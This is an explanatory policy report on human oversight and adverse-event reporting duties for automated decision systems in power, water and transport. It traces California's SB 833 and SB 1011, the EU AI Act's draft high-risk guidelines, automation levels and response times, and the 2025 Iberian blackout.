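# Human oversight and adverse-event reporting for automated decision systems in power, water and transport

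## The two duties and the systems they apply to

Power grids, water works and transport networks count as critical infrastructure because their failure would seriously damage public health, safety or the economy. The utilities, carriers and agencies that run them (here called "operating companies") increasingly rely on automated decision systems. An automated decision system is software that issues a score, recommendation or command to assist or replace a human decision. Some of these systems use machine learning, while others follow fixed rules that an engineer wrote years ago.

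Lawmakers have responded with two duties. A person must oversee the software, and the operating company must report adverse events to a public authority. An adverse event is one in which the software caused or contributed to harm, disruption or a serious hazard. California's Senate Bill 833, which never became law, contained both duties for ten days in July 2025. It illustrates what each duty involves and why a legislature might want them together.

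### How a control room runs a network

Power, water and transport networks share a basic arrangement. Sensors measure the state of the network. A remote-control system called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) carries the readings to a control room and commands back to the equipment. Protective devices act automatically when a serious fault occurs. Control-room operators monitor the network and make the decisions that are not automated.

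On a power grid, generation has to match consumption from second to second because the wires store almost no energy. Sensors in substations measure voltage and current and show whether each circuit breaker is open or closed. Control-room operators use these readings to call for more or less generation, and to move power off a line that is close to its limit. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, manages about 1,250 generating units and serves more than 27 million customers, according to its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). Protective relays work separately, comparing the current on a line with a preset limit. If a falling tree causes a short circuit, the relay trips the breaker within a fraction of a second, too quickly for anyone to approve the action first.

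A water works runs at a slower pace because tanks and reservoirs often hold hours of supply. Sensors track tank levels, pressure, flow, and the water's cloudiness and chlorine content. Small industrial computers at each site start a pump when a tank falls below a set level and stop it at a higher one, and they adjust chemical doses as the flow changes. Protective devices include relief valves and interlocks. One common interlock shuts off a dosing pump when the water it feeds stops flowing. Some small works leave the control room unstaffed overnight and send alarms to an employee's phone.

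Railways detect trains with electrical circuits in the track or with axle counters. A dispatcher sets the routes, interlocking logic blocks any route that conflicts with another, and on many lines a protection system brakes a train that passes a stop signal. On roads, cameras and detectors in the pavement send data to the signal controllers at junctions, and a separate monitor switches the junction to flashing lights if two conflicting streams of traffic get a green light at the same time. Bus and truck fleets have dispatch rooms where staff follow each vehicle by satellite positioning and send instructions to drivers.

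### What software now decides or recommends

The clearest recent example from the power sector is in California. In the power industry, an "outage" is often a line or generator that its owner has taken out of service for repair, not a blackout. Owners request these outages in advance, and staff at the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's high-voltage grid, must check each request because two outages that are harmless separately can overload a third line when they coincide. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* describes how staff do this manually by reading the requests, finding old records, entering figures into the grid software and calculating the effect.

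CAISO also coordinates reliability for much of the western United States. Khuhro (2026), in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, reports that CAISO receives more than 500 new generation requests and 200 new transmission requests a day, which take analysts about 40 hours for each day of outages. In 2025 CAISO began to pilot Genie, a tool built on large language models, and by 2026 it was in production. Every night Genie checks more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes. It compares each one with past outages, runs modelling and market checks, scans for keywords and flags anomalies before the reviewers start work. Other parts of the tool answer questions about operating procedures, with citations, and monitor critical outages as conditions change. The reviewers still make the final decisions. At the pilot stage, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan had promised in *Exploring AI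 to support smarter grid management* that the tool's suggestions would stay advisory.

Khuhro is an executive at OATI, the company that built Genie, and the results are mostly about speed. They do not include how often Genie fails to flag a request that should have raised concern. When that question came up at an industry panel Khuhro describes, the panelists recommended benchmarking against older methods and keeping people in the loop as a second line of defence, an approach that relies heavily on the reviewer.

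In Texas, ERCOT listed more modest uses in August 2025. One tool forecasts how much charge the grid's batteries will hold and how much power large flexible customers will draw. Another flags odd price movements in the electricity market.

In transport, some software acts without waiting for anyone. The California Department of Transportation has deployed adaptive traffic signals on pilot corridors, according to *SB 833* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The software uses live traffic data to adjust the timing of the lights, with the aim of reducing congestion and emissions.

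Water lags behind, at least in that analysis. The only entry there from the state's water regulator concerns using machine learning to analyse data, not to run a treatment plant. The everyday automated decisions in a water works, such as when to start a pump or how much chlorine to add, need no machine learning. But software still makes them in place of a person, and a wrong decision can empty a tank.

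Official counts of these systems are not much help. California's Department of Technology surveyed 204 state bodies about "high-risk" automated decision systems, meaning those that assist or replace decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. All 198 that replied reported having none. The committee found this difficult to reconcile with the broad use of AI in agencies that manage infrastructure. The definition may explain part of the gap, since retiming a traffic light, for example, has no legal effect.

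New York's regulators opened an audit on 17 September 2026 of how gas, water and electric utilities use AI (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). The uses include facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service (King, 2026, *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*). Utilities are to file reports on their AI operations twice a year (The News International, 2026, *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use*). Regulators can learn from such an inventory where the software is, but adverse-event reporting is a separate duty that begins when the software fails.

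### Approval, supervision and later review

"Human oversight" can mean several different jobs. One is prior approval, where a person must accept each proposed action before it happens. In Genie, for example, a maintenance request waits until a reviewer decides.

Under supervisory control, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Approving every traffic light change would be impractical, but an engineer in a traffic centre can watch a corridor and return its signals to a fixed timetable if the queues look abnormal.

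In later review, a person checks a batch of past actions, perhaps a week's worth, for mistakes. This comes too late to prevent any harm those actions caused, but it may prevent a repeat. An operating company can combine later review with live supervision, which SB 833 eventually allowed.

Human oversight depends heavily on the time budget, the interval between the first sign of trouble and the point when it is too late to prevent harm. A short circuit leaves no time for a person to act, while a maintenance request for the next day leaves hours.

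### What SB 833 required

State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced the bill on 21 February 2025. The successive texts on CalMatters' *SB 833* page show that it did not begin with both duties.

| Text of | Oversight | Adverse-event reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 21 February 2025 | Statement of intent only | None |
| 26 March 2025 | Real-time monitoring and prior approval, with an exemption for some existing systems | None |
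| 7 July 2025 | Much as in March | Reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services |
| 17 July 2025 | Real-time monitoring and prior approval, with periodic review as the alternative | None |

The Senate passed the March version on 3 June by 37 votes to 0. It would have been the first such law in the nation, according to *Senate Approves McNerney’s Bill to Ensure Human Oversight of AI*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office.

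The final text applied to state agencies responsible for operating, managing, overseeing or controlling access to critical infrastructure. The bill calls such an agency an "operator", a word that in a control room means the person on shift. The sectors it covered included energy, transportation, and water and wastewater. It did not cover private utilities. McNerney's later SB 1011 addressed that gap for electricity and gas, according to DiFeliciantonio (2026) in *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure*. The earlier bill would probably not have covered Genie either, because CAISO is a nonprofit corporation.

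By 1 July 2026, each agency had to make sure that a human monitored the system's operations in real time and that a human reviewed and approved any plan or action before execution. The only exception applied when the agency's oversight personnel determined that prior approval was "substantially disruptive" to the system's operation. The agency then had to review the system's actions periodically for accuracy and reliability instead, but a human still had to monitor the system in real time.

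The March version exempted an existing system if the required oversight would cause an immediate pause that destabilised it. That exemption was narrower than the July exception, which was open to any system, but it waived both monitoring and approval, whereas the July exception kept some human check in place.

The exception was also loosely written. The text did not define "substantially disruptive" or set a minimum interval for the periodic review, and nobody outside the agency had to agree that the exception applied. Adaptive traffic signals would easily have qualified, and rightly so, but a system whose approvals were merely tedious might have qualified too. The text also did not require that the person monitoring a system in real time be able to stop it, so that person might only have been able to watch.

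Each agency also had to designate at least one employee as oversight personnel, who had to complete annual training from the Department of Technology in AI safety protocols and risk management. Once a year, the oversight personnel had to assess the agency's compliance, the system's performance and safety, and its risks, including any that could lead to mass casualties or to property damage above $500,000. They also had to identify any changes needed to the oversight arrangements and send the department a summary.

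### The reporting scheme and its removal

The 7 July text defined an adverse event by its consequences. Death counted, as did a serious injury requiring medical treatment, a significant disruption lasting more than one hour, a compromise of sensitive data affecting more than 100 people, and a financial loss above $50,000. So did two kinds of event in which the worst might not have happened: a system failure that required manual intervention to prevent harm or restore service, and a failure that could reasonably lead to mass casualties or widespread infrastructure failure. The deadlines ran from detection:

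- 4 hours for an event posing an ongoing urgent threat to public health or safety
- 24 hours for death or serious physical injury
- 72 hours for significant disruption or data compromise
- 14 calendar days for anything else

The definition of detection was poorly drafted. It dated detection to the first business day on which the agency knew of the event, or should have known of it with reasonable diligence. Under a literal reading, the four-hour clock for a failure on Saturday morning would have started on Monday.

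The civil penalty was at most $500 for every seven days without a report. An organisation that failed to report an event for a full year would have owed at most about $26,000, roughly half the financial loss that made an event reportable.

McNerney agreed to strike the reporting provisions before the committee hearing on 16 July. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis attributes the decision to "concerns" and to potential conflicts with unnamed related bills. One of these was probably SB 53, which was then pending and contained reporting requirements for large AI developers. The technology industry, led by the trade group TechNet, had objected to the scheme's short deadlines, vague coverage and risks to confidential information. The analysis notes that the removal appeared to eliminate the opponents' main concern. The committee then passed the bill 15 to 0, and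 the amended text followed on 17 July.

The oversight half did not get much further. On 20 August 2025 the Assembly Appropriations Committee placed the bill on its suspense file, where it holds costly bills for a later decision, and it then postponed the hearing set for 29 August. Cost was the obvious difficulty. The committee's analysis, which CalMatters reproduces, estimated expenses of $1.8 million in the first year for the Department of Technology and about $4.6 million for the Office of Emergency Services. The total across all agencies might reach tens of millions of dollars a year, according to the analysis. On 13 August 2026, six weeks after the bill's deadline for agencies to comply, the committee held the bill in committee. The two-year legislative session has since ended, so reviving the proposal would require a new bill.

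### Why the duties belong together

Oversight should stop errors before they do harm, and reporting should reveal the ones that oversight misses. Suppose a reviewer approves a maintenance request that the software wrongly marked as routine, and a power line overloads the next afternoon. The approval log will show that a human reviewed the request, as the rule requires, but only a report of the overload will show that the review failed.

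The deleted scheme made this connection explicit by requiring each report to cover the status of human oversight at the time of the incident, how effective it had been in detecting or preventing the incident, and any changes the organisation was making to it. Failures that needed manual intervention were also reportable, so the Office of Emergency Services would have received reports of some of the overseers' successes as well as their misses. Misses alone are hard to interpret, because ten in a year is much more alarming if the overseers caught two other failures than if they caught five hundred.

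Reporting in turn depends on oversight, because somebody has to notice the event and work out what the software did. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) thought that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. An agency in that position might file no reports for years, but this would be very weak evidence that no reportable events had occurred.

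Once the reporting scheme was gone, the bill's main evidence on whether oversight worked was the annual assessment, which the oversight personnel themselves would have written.

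## Deciding which systems are covered

A law on human oversight has to define the software it applies to, and that definition can matter more than the duty it imposes. Requiring human approval before each action suits a tool like Genie, but it would stop a protective relay from working.

California's Senate Bill 1011, which Senator McNerney introduced on 10 February 2026 while SB 833 was stalled, would have covered most of the software that electricity and gas utilities use to run their networks. The EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence that entered into force in August 2024, is narrower, covering AI in infrastructure only where it serves as a "safety component".

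### SB 1011 and the recloser

SB 1011 covered automated decision systems, with or without machine learning, if they assisted or replaced "discretionary" human decisions and materially affected people. It exempted spam filters, firewalls, calculators and databases.

A system became "high-risk" if it performed any function on a long list. The list included proposing or carrying out switching on the grid, changing a pressure setting on a gas pipeline, ranking power lines for shutdown in fire weather, recommending whether to send out a crew, and updating the maps and equipment records that engineers rely on. A person had to approve every outcome of such a system, and a licensed engineer had to approve any outcome that amounted to an engineering decision. The system could not carry out actions or update records on its own.

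Before putting a high-risk system into service, the utility had to file a safety plan and run the system in a "staging mode", with people auditing and approving every change. The default trial period was 18 months. The bill also required certain failures to be reported. According to the legislature's lawyers, whose summary appears in CalMatters' *SB 1011* (2026), it required 180 days' notice to unions before software materially changed their members' jobs.

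The high-risk definition would have covered automatic reclosers, gas shut-off valves, wildfire models and SCADA systems, according to *SB 1011* (2026), a staff analysis by the California Senate Energy, Utilities and Communications Committee for the hearing on 13 April.

An automatic recloser is a switch on a power line that measures the current passing through it. When a branch touches the wires and the current jumps above a preset limit, the recloser opens and the line goes dead. It waits briefly and closes again. Often the branch has fallen clear by then, and customers notice only a flicker. If the current jumps again, the recloser opens again, and after a few failed attempts it stays open until a crew arrives. Nobody in a control room approves these steps, but an engineer chooses the limit, the waiting time and the number of attempts in advance.

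Automatic shut-off valves on gas pipelines work in a similar way, closing when the pressure changes abnormally or a seismic sensor detects an earthquake. The staff warned that the approval requirement might prevent utilities from using such devices. If anything, this warning was too mild, because the bill separately prohibited high-risk systems that could act independently. The bill also left unclear whether the rules applied to equipment already in service, so utilities might have had to put working reclosers through 18 months of staging.

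The committee's staff took the bill to mean that a recloser replaces a "discretionary" decision. The bill's supporters could have replied that dispatchers never decided fault by fault whether to restore power, but a utility facing enforcement would have been rash to rely on that argument.

### The unions' case and the utilities' objection

The California Federation of Labor Unions, a co-sponsor of the bill, was worried about different software. Its argument, quoted in the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1011* (2026), began with AI tools that search documents. The federation feared that utilities would extend such tools into core operational decisions without proper controls, and that small errors in a map or a control recommendation could then lead to an undetected gas leak or a wildfire. It also argued that automation could displace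 the experienced engineers and field staff who keep the network safe.

The definition covered far more systems than these concerns justified. They are reasonable concerns about generative AI, and the utilities commission had no specific safety rules for AI in grid operations. But a recloser neither hallucinates nor displaces engineers, so they are poor reasons to regulate one.

The California Municipal Utilities Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, called the bill a "de-facto ban" on automated decision systems. It pointed out that the exemptions included spam filters but not reclosers or the platforms that utilities use to manage the grid. "Ban" was a fair description for devices that act by themselves but an exaggeration for advisory tools, which a utility could still have used after a long trial and with a person approving each recommendation.

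The broad definition was harmful mainly because of the duty attached to it. A utility could list all its reclosers in an inventory, or log their operations, without making the grid less safe, but it could not approve each operation in advance.

### How the bill shrank

The committee passed the bill by 13 votes to 3, with extensive amendments to follow. The text of 22 April replaced "automated decision system" with "artificial intelligence model", meaning a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. It also removed staging mode and the reporting duty, which had already been removed from SB 833. Instead, it required the California Public Utilities Commission to adopt standards for utilities' use of AI by 1 January 2028, and allowed it to prohibit a model that would harm safe, affordable and reliable service.

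A recloser that compares a current with a preset limit does not infer anything in the ordinary sense, so the new definition probably excluded it. But the California Chamber of Commerce, in a statement reproduced in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 1011* (2026), argued that the definition still covered outage management systems, power plant controls and other technology that utilities had used for decades. San Diego Gas and Electric and Southern California Gas had opposed the original bill "unless amended" and were still opposed in May.

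The April text also set four conditions for the people who approve an AI model's output. They needed relevant expertise, enough time and information to evaluate the output, and authority to reject it without being penalized. The utility also could not impose a workflow or performance target that made rejection impractical. The last two conditions were the most valuable part of the rewrite, because approval means little if the reviewer cannot realistically reject the output.

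The Senate Appropriations Committee removed all four on 14 May. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 1011* (2026) put the utilities commission's expenses in the high hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and said that giving the commission more flexibility could reduce the state's costs. The committee also deleted the list of AI uses that needed human approval. The amended text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1011* (2026), instead required approval rules for any use that was "high risk, safety sensitive, or would have a material operational impact". It defined none of these terms, so the commission would have had to decide which uses were covered.

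On 28 May the Senate moved the bill to its inactive file at McNerney's request, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026). The full Senate never voted on it, and it lapsed with the session.

### The EU's safety-component test

In the EU, the important label is again "high-risk". Systems with this label require human oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act, and their serious incidents must be reported under Article 73. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, explain how the Commission interprets the label.

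The software must be an AI system, which the Act defines, like the amended SB 1011, by its capacity to infer outputs from inputs. The Commission notes that many automated decision systems do not qualify. For infrastructure, McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing on the draft, lists three further conditions, all of which must hold:

- The provider intends the system to be used as a safety component.
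- The system is meant to help run road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of electricity, gas, water or heat.
- The operating company is a designated "critical entity" under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, an EU law on organisations that provide essential services.

Because of the last condition, the same product can be high-risk at a large water company and unregulated at a small one. The condition also makes classification harder for providers, which must classify a product before selling it but may not know whether a buyer has been designated, since operating companies need not disclose this. An operating company can instead require high-risk compliance in its procurement documents, but only if its purchasing staff know to ask for it.

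A safety component must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure against risks of physical harm or property damage. The draft recognises six safety functions:

- watching for situations that could directly cause physical harm
- finding maintenance needs that could directly weaken the infrastructure if nobody attends to them
- shielding the infrastructure itself, so that physical harm does not occur
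- keeping possible harm under control or within limits
- softening the effects of harm that does occur
- controlling or supervising another system that has one of these functions

Systems that merely inform staff, optimise performance or reduce costs fall outside, as do those used solely for cybersecurity.

Even the final guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Commission accepted comments until 23 July 2026, according to its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page. It planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, but had apparently not done so by early December.

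### Anomalies in, warnings out

The test is hardest to apply to software that advises a control room. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives, as a high-risk example, AI that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on critical functions such as load distribution, grid stability or shutdown procedures. Its examples of systems that are not high-risk include AI that predicts an outage and warns the control room, where an operator may then switch loads to prevent it, and AI that detects anomalies "in data patterns when operating electricity grids" for a human to check. The wording of this last example is almost identical to that of the high-risk one.

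One of the Commission's reasons for exempting outage warnings is that a false warning does not cause an outage. This leaves out missed warnings, which are more dangerous than false ones if staff have come to take the absence of a warning to mean that all is well (a form of automation bias). False warnings can also do harm, because switching loads in response to one moves power onto other lines, which may be close to their limits.

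Another reason is that the system does not act by itself and only adds to the control room's options. But the high-risk anomaly detector does not act by itself either. The European Commission says elsewhere in the draft that human involvement "has no effect" on whether a system falls within a high-risk use. Human involvement can help a provider claim a separate exemption for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, but adding a human check is not enough to qualify.

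The best reason for not classing the grid warning system as high-risk is that it is only one of several safeguards, so the grid can operate safely without it. The same reasoning would also explain why AI that spots overweight objects on weak bridges is high-risk, even though it only detects them and the Commission describes it as an additional safety component. If it fails, the bridge may collapse without warning.

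On this reading, the examples differ in whether something else would catch the failure. That is a sensible engineering test, but the provider is poorly placed to apply it because the backups belong to the operating company. That company may retire an older alarm once the AI has worked well for a few years, which would make the AI warning system essential even though its code and label had not changed.

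Exempting systems because an outage interrupts a service but breaks nothing would also exempt much of the software that supports grid stability, which the Commission treats as high-risk. As drafted, the distinction between exempt and high-risk systems does not work for advisory systems. The final guidelines could fix this by basing classification on what happens when a system fails silently and its usual backups are absent.

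### When the rules apply, and to which existing systems

The high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them, mainly because the technical standards companies need to show they comply were not ready. Only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by October, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated that month.

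| Systems | Date |
|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, including critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems already in use by public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The 2030 date in the Commission's draft is the deadline for older systems, and it was already in the original Act. The law firm Cooley presents it as a general extension for systems intended for public authorities, but a public water authority that buys a new high-risk system in 2028 should not count on having until 2030 to comply.

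The rules are more lenient for private companies. A high-risk system already in use on 2 December 2027 stays exempt unless its design changes significantly. Cooley says the exemption applies to a type and model, not just to individual units, so a provider that lawfully sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical units afterwards. Infrastructure equipment often stays in service for decades, so a private grid company could be running exempt systems well into the 2040s. It is unclear whether a model that its provider retrains every few months would stay exempt, since the accumulated changes may at some point amount to a new design.

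### Vehicles, trains and aircraft

The critical-infrastructure category includes road traffic but not railways or aviation. AI built into a car, train or aircraft can still be high-risk as part of a regulated product, but most of the AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply to it directly. EU safety laws for these products already require authorities to approve a vehicle or aircraft type before it enters service. The AI Act amends those laws so that the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new technical rules for each sector.

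This treatment is meant to spare manufacturers two overlapping sets of safety checks. According to Cooley, the 2026 regulation extended it to machinery for the same reason. The software that steers an automated bus therefore falls mainly under vehicle law, while the AI that controls the traffic lights on its route can fall under the AI Act's own high-risk rules.

### Five systems under both rules

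The EU column below assumes that the operating company is a designated critical entity.

| System | SB 1011 as introduced | EU AI Act, on the draft guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Recloser with preset limits | High-risk, and could not act by itself | Not an AI system |
| Chlorine-dosing controller | Outside the bill | Not an AI system if it follows fixed rules; probably high-risk if it uses machine learning |
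| Electricity demand forecast | Covered, but probably not high-risk | Not high-risk |
| Adaptive traffic lights | Outside the bill | High-risk if AI changes the signals |
| AI switching adviser | High-risk, with approval of each recommendation | Probably high-risk if meant to keep the grid stable |

The recloser's safety function is clearer than those in most of the Commission's examples, and the AI Act excludes it only because it operates on a preset limit. If a manufacturer replaced that limit with a trained model that distinguished a passing branch from a fallen wire, the device would probably become high-risk. It could still operate automatically, because Article 14 does not require a person to approve every action.

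SB 1011 did not apply to water, so it did not cover chlorine controllers, although its high-risk list for electricity and gas included changing a set point, which these controllers do. In the EU, a controller that follows an engineer's formula is not an AI system. A machine-learning controller is harder to classify because the draft emphasises the physical integrity of infrastructure, and a wrong dose harms the people who drink the water but not the pipes. However, the European Commission treats AI that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water as high-risk, so contamination seems to count, and a machine-learning dosing controller would probably be high-risk too.

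A demand forecast fits SB 1011's basic definition, which included statistical modelling, so staff would have needed a way to override it. It would probably have escaped the high-risk list because it proposes no switching or other action. The Commission exempts demand forecasts because other systems handle the grid's core safety functions. The Commission even exempts AI that forecasts imbalances between supply and demand at 15-minute intervals. It accepts that a malfunction could affect grid stability but considers the link to harm indirect. This is a gap, because a forecast that is badly wrong on a hot evening can leave a grid short of generation.

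The Commission treats AI that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, but not AI that analyses traffic flow without directly triggering any change. A city could therefore avoid the high-risk rules by having an engineer enter the AI's recommended timings by hand. The engineer could then catch a mistake, but only by checking the timings instead of copying them.

A switching adviser recommends which circuit breakers to open or close when a line is close to overloading. SB 1011 named switching, so a human, often a licensed engineer, would have had to approve every recommendation. Under the EU draft, the adviser resembles both the high-risk anomaly detector and the exempt outage warning. Its classification would depend largely on the purpose the provider describes, and the European Commission counts sales materials and technical documents as evidence of that purpose. A provider might keep the adviser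 outside the high-risk rules by consistently presenting it as a way to reduce energy losses, but probably not if it advertises the adviser as protection against cascading blackouts.

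## Matching human control to the time available

SB 833 and the EU's AI Act both require a person to oversee certain systems, but neither sets a response time. A person can prevent harm only by completing a response before the harm becomes unavoidable. As an inequality:

notice + diagnose + decide + act < time budget

- Notice: the time from the first sign of trouble until a person becomes aware of it
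- Diagnose: the time that person needs to understand what is wrong well enough to look for a remedy
- Decide: the time to choose a remedy, including any phone call or permission
- Act: the time to carry out the remedy, including the equipment's own delay before it has any effect
- Time budget: as before, the time from the first sign of trouble until it is too late to prevent the harm

If responses take four minutes on average and the time budget is five, many will still come too late. A careful operating company would compare the shortest time budget it expects with a slow response, such as the slowest one in twenty, rather than an average one.

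Diagnosis also tends to take longest when staff have the least time to act. A major disturbance on a power grid can set off hundreds or even thousands of alarms, according to *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021), a report for the US Department of Energy. Staff often have to do several tasks at once, each with its own deadline, using tools whose outputs they must read separately.

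Advisory software may help operators decide in time. ERCOT expects machine learning to speed up its staff's decisions at critical moments by giving them real-time recommendations. But somebody still has to check each recommendation, which uses up some of the time saved. If checking takes three minutes and the time budget is two, the control-room operator can only accept the recommendation on trust or ignore it.

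Prior approval is also practical only if staff can handle the number of requests. By Khuhro's figures for California's grid, each maintenance request gets roughly three and a half minutes of an analyst's time, which is brisk but possible. A city that retimes 300 junctions every 90 seconds would need 12,000 approvals an hour.

### Ten levels of automation

Engineers often describe the division of work between people and machines with a scale from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*. In slightly shortened form, its levels are:

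| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it judges this necessary |
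| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

Prior approval is level 5, a veto window is level 6, and supervisory control starts at level 7. The 2000 paper also divides a task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out), and each stage can have its own level. Genie, for example, is highly automated in the first two stages, but people still make the decisions.

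The scale has no measure of time, apart from the unspecified limit at level 6. An advisory system at level 5 gives a person real control if they have an hour to consider each recommendation, but almost none if they have ten seconds. Parasuraman and colleagues recognised this problem and accepted that a nuclear reactor should drop its control rods automatically, because the staff cannot reliably respond in time. But designers who use the scale have to consider the available time separately.

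The scale also leaves out the limits people set on a system in advance. A recloser that reports its operations to the control room sits at level 7, and so would a trained model that could switch any line in the network. An engineer has fixed everything the recloser can do, but perhaps nobody knows in advance what the model will do.

### From milliseconds to hours

Protective relays work in milliseconds. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) simulates grid failures in which the relays that protect power plants from high voltage have a delay of either 50 milliseconds or one second. People can therefore control a relay only by choosing its limit and delay beforehand, and by reviewing its operations afterwards to see whether those choices were right.

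Even automatic remedies can be too slow. In one simulated case, disconnecting a large load pushed the voltage at a plant past its relay's limit within 5 milliseconds. The fastest corrective device on that model grid needed 20 milliseconds to start.

Automatic generation control is a program in the control centre that continually adjusts the output of power stations, within seconds, to hold the grid's frequency and its planned exchanges with neighbouring grids. In Spain, the reserve controlled this way must respond within 30 seconds and last for 15 minutes, according to *2025-April-28*, a university blog on that year's blackout. Nobody could usefully approve each adjustment, but a series of bad adjustments often takes minutes to cause trouble. Supervisory control can therefore work if engineers limit how far each command can move a power station's output and the person watching can suspend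 the program.

A car at 100 km/h that brakes at 7 metres per second squared takes about four seconds and 55 metres to stop. American road designers conventionally allow a driver 2.5 seconds to notice a hazard and react, during which the car travels another 69 metres. A person supervising an automated car has to react within the same few seconds, so an emergency stop has to be automatic unless that person is already watching the road.

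At 160 km/h, with a deceleration of 0.7 metres per second squared, a train needs about a minute and 1.4 kilometres to stop, so a driver who first sees an obstacle at 500 metres cannot stop in time. Railways give drivers earlier warning by placing a caution signal at least a full braking distance before the stop signal. The time available to an operator is therefore partly a design choice, and warning operators earlier can help more than having them react faster.

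Dispatch instructions, which tell power stations how much to generate, usually allow minutes for a decision. Spanish grid staff, for example, activate replacement reserves manually within 30 minutes. A veto window suits this timescale. The software might announce an instruction and carry it out two minutes later unless the dispatcher cancels it. The window must be long enough for the dispatcher to notice a problem, diagnose it and decide whether to cancel, and the delay must do no harm.

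If the person overseeing a system does not respond, the system takes no action under prior approval but goes ahead under a veto. Prior approval is therefore better when a wrong action would be worse than a missed one, as when re-energising a line on which a crew may be working. A veto is better when delay is more dangerous than a wrong action.

A grid failure in the Czech Republic on 4 July 2025 fell near the bottom of this range. It lasted about eight minutes and ended with the loss of about 28% of consumption in the national grid operator's area, according to ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators (*Grid Incident in Czech Republic on 4 July 2025*, 2025). A broken wire first put a 400 kV line out of service. A couple of minutes later, generation unexpectedly fell in one part of the system and other lines began to overload (ENTSO-E, *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic*,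 2026). Eight minutes might be enough for a rehearsed response, such as ordering a named plant to change its output, but it is very little time to work out why generation has dropped.

Prior approval works best when people have hours to decide, as they do with next-day maintenance requests and most changes to a water works' settings. But someone must be available to give it. If a small works has six hours of supply in its tank and nobody on site for eight, the tank could run dry before anyone arrives, unless an alarm reaches an employee who can respond.

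### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power at 12:33 p.m. The blackout affected more than 50 million people and lasted up to 16 hours in parts of Spain, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. A panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators published its final report on 20 March 2026.

ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) lists the causes as oscillations, gaps in voltage control, differing voltage rules, rapid cuts in output, generator disconnections and uneven stabilising equipment. AI did not cause the blackout. The case is relevant here because control-room operators could see trouble for half an hour before a collapse that no person could have stopped.

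The voltage on a grid depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that supplies reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Lightly loaded high-voltage lines supply reactive power, so voltage tends to rise when less power flows through them.

Spain had three main ways to absorb reactive power. Conventional power stations were supposed to adjust automatically as the voltage changed. Most wind and solar plants absorbed an amount proportional to their output, whatever the voltage. The third was shunt reactors, large coils that staff connected and disconnected manually.

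Voltages began to vary noticeably from about 10:30. From 12:03, power and voltage swung up and down about every second and a half for nearly five minutes. A slower oscillation followed from 12:19 to 12:22. Staff at Red Eléctrica, Spain's grid operator, connected more lines, reduced exports to France and Portugal and changed the settings of a direct-current link to France. They also disconnected some shunt reactors, because the oscillations were pulling the voltage down.

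These measures stopped the oscillations but tended to raise the voltage. From 12:22 the staff reconnected reactors. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) recounts that they also looked for another conventional power station to steady the voltage in the south. The gas plant they chose needed an hour and a half to start.

The fast phase began at 12:32:00. Over the next 48 seconds, large wind and solar plants cut their output by about 500 MW, so they absorbed less reactive power and the voltage climbed. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped, disconnecting 355 MW of generation that had been absorbing reactive power. The voltage rose further, and 19 seconds later plants near Badajoz supplying 727 MW disconnected. Another 928 MW disconnected in the next two seconds. The Spanish system collapsed at 12:33:24, 84 seconds after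 the fast phase began and 27 seconds after the Granada trip.

| Time | State of the grid | What people could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 10:30 to 12:03 | Voltage varies, within limits | Order another power station, if they did so by about 11:00 |
| 12:03 to 12:22 | Two oscillations | Switch lines, cut exports and switch reactors, as they did |
| 12:22 to 12:32 | Voltage climbs, still within limits | Reconnect more reactors |
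| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Voltage rises fast | Very little, unless a switching order was already prepared |
| 12:32:57 to 12:33:24 | Generators disconnect in a cascade | Nothing |

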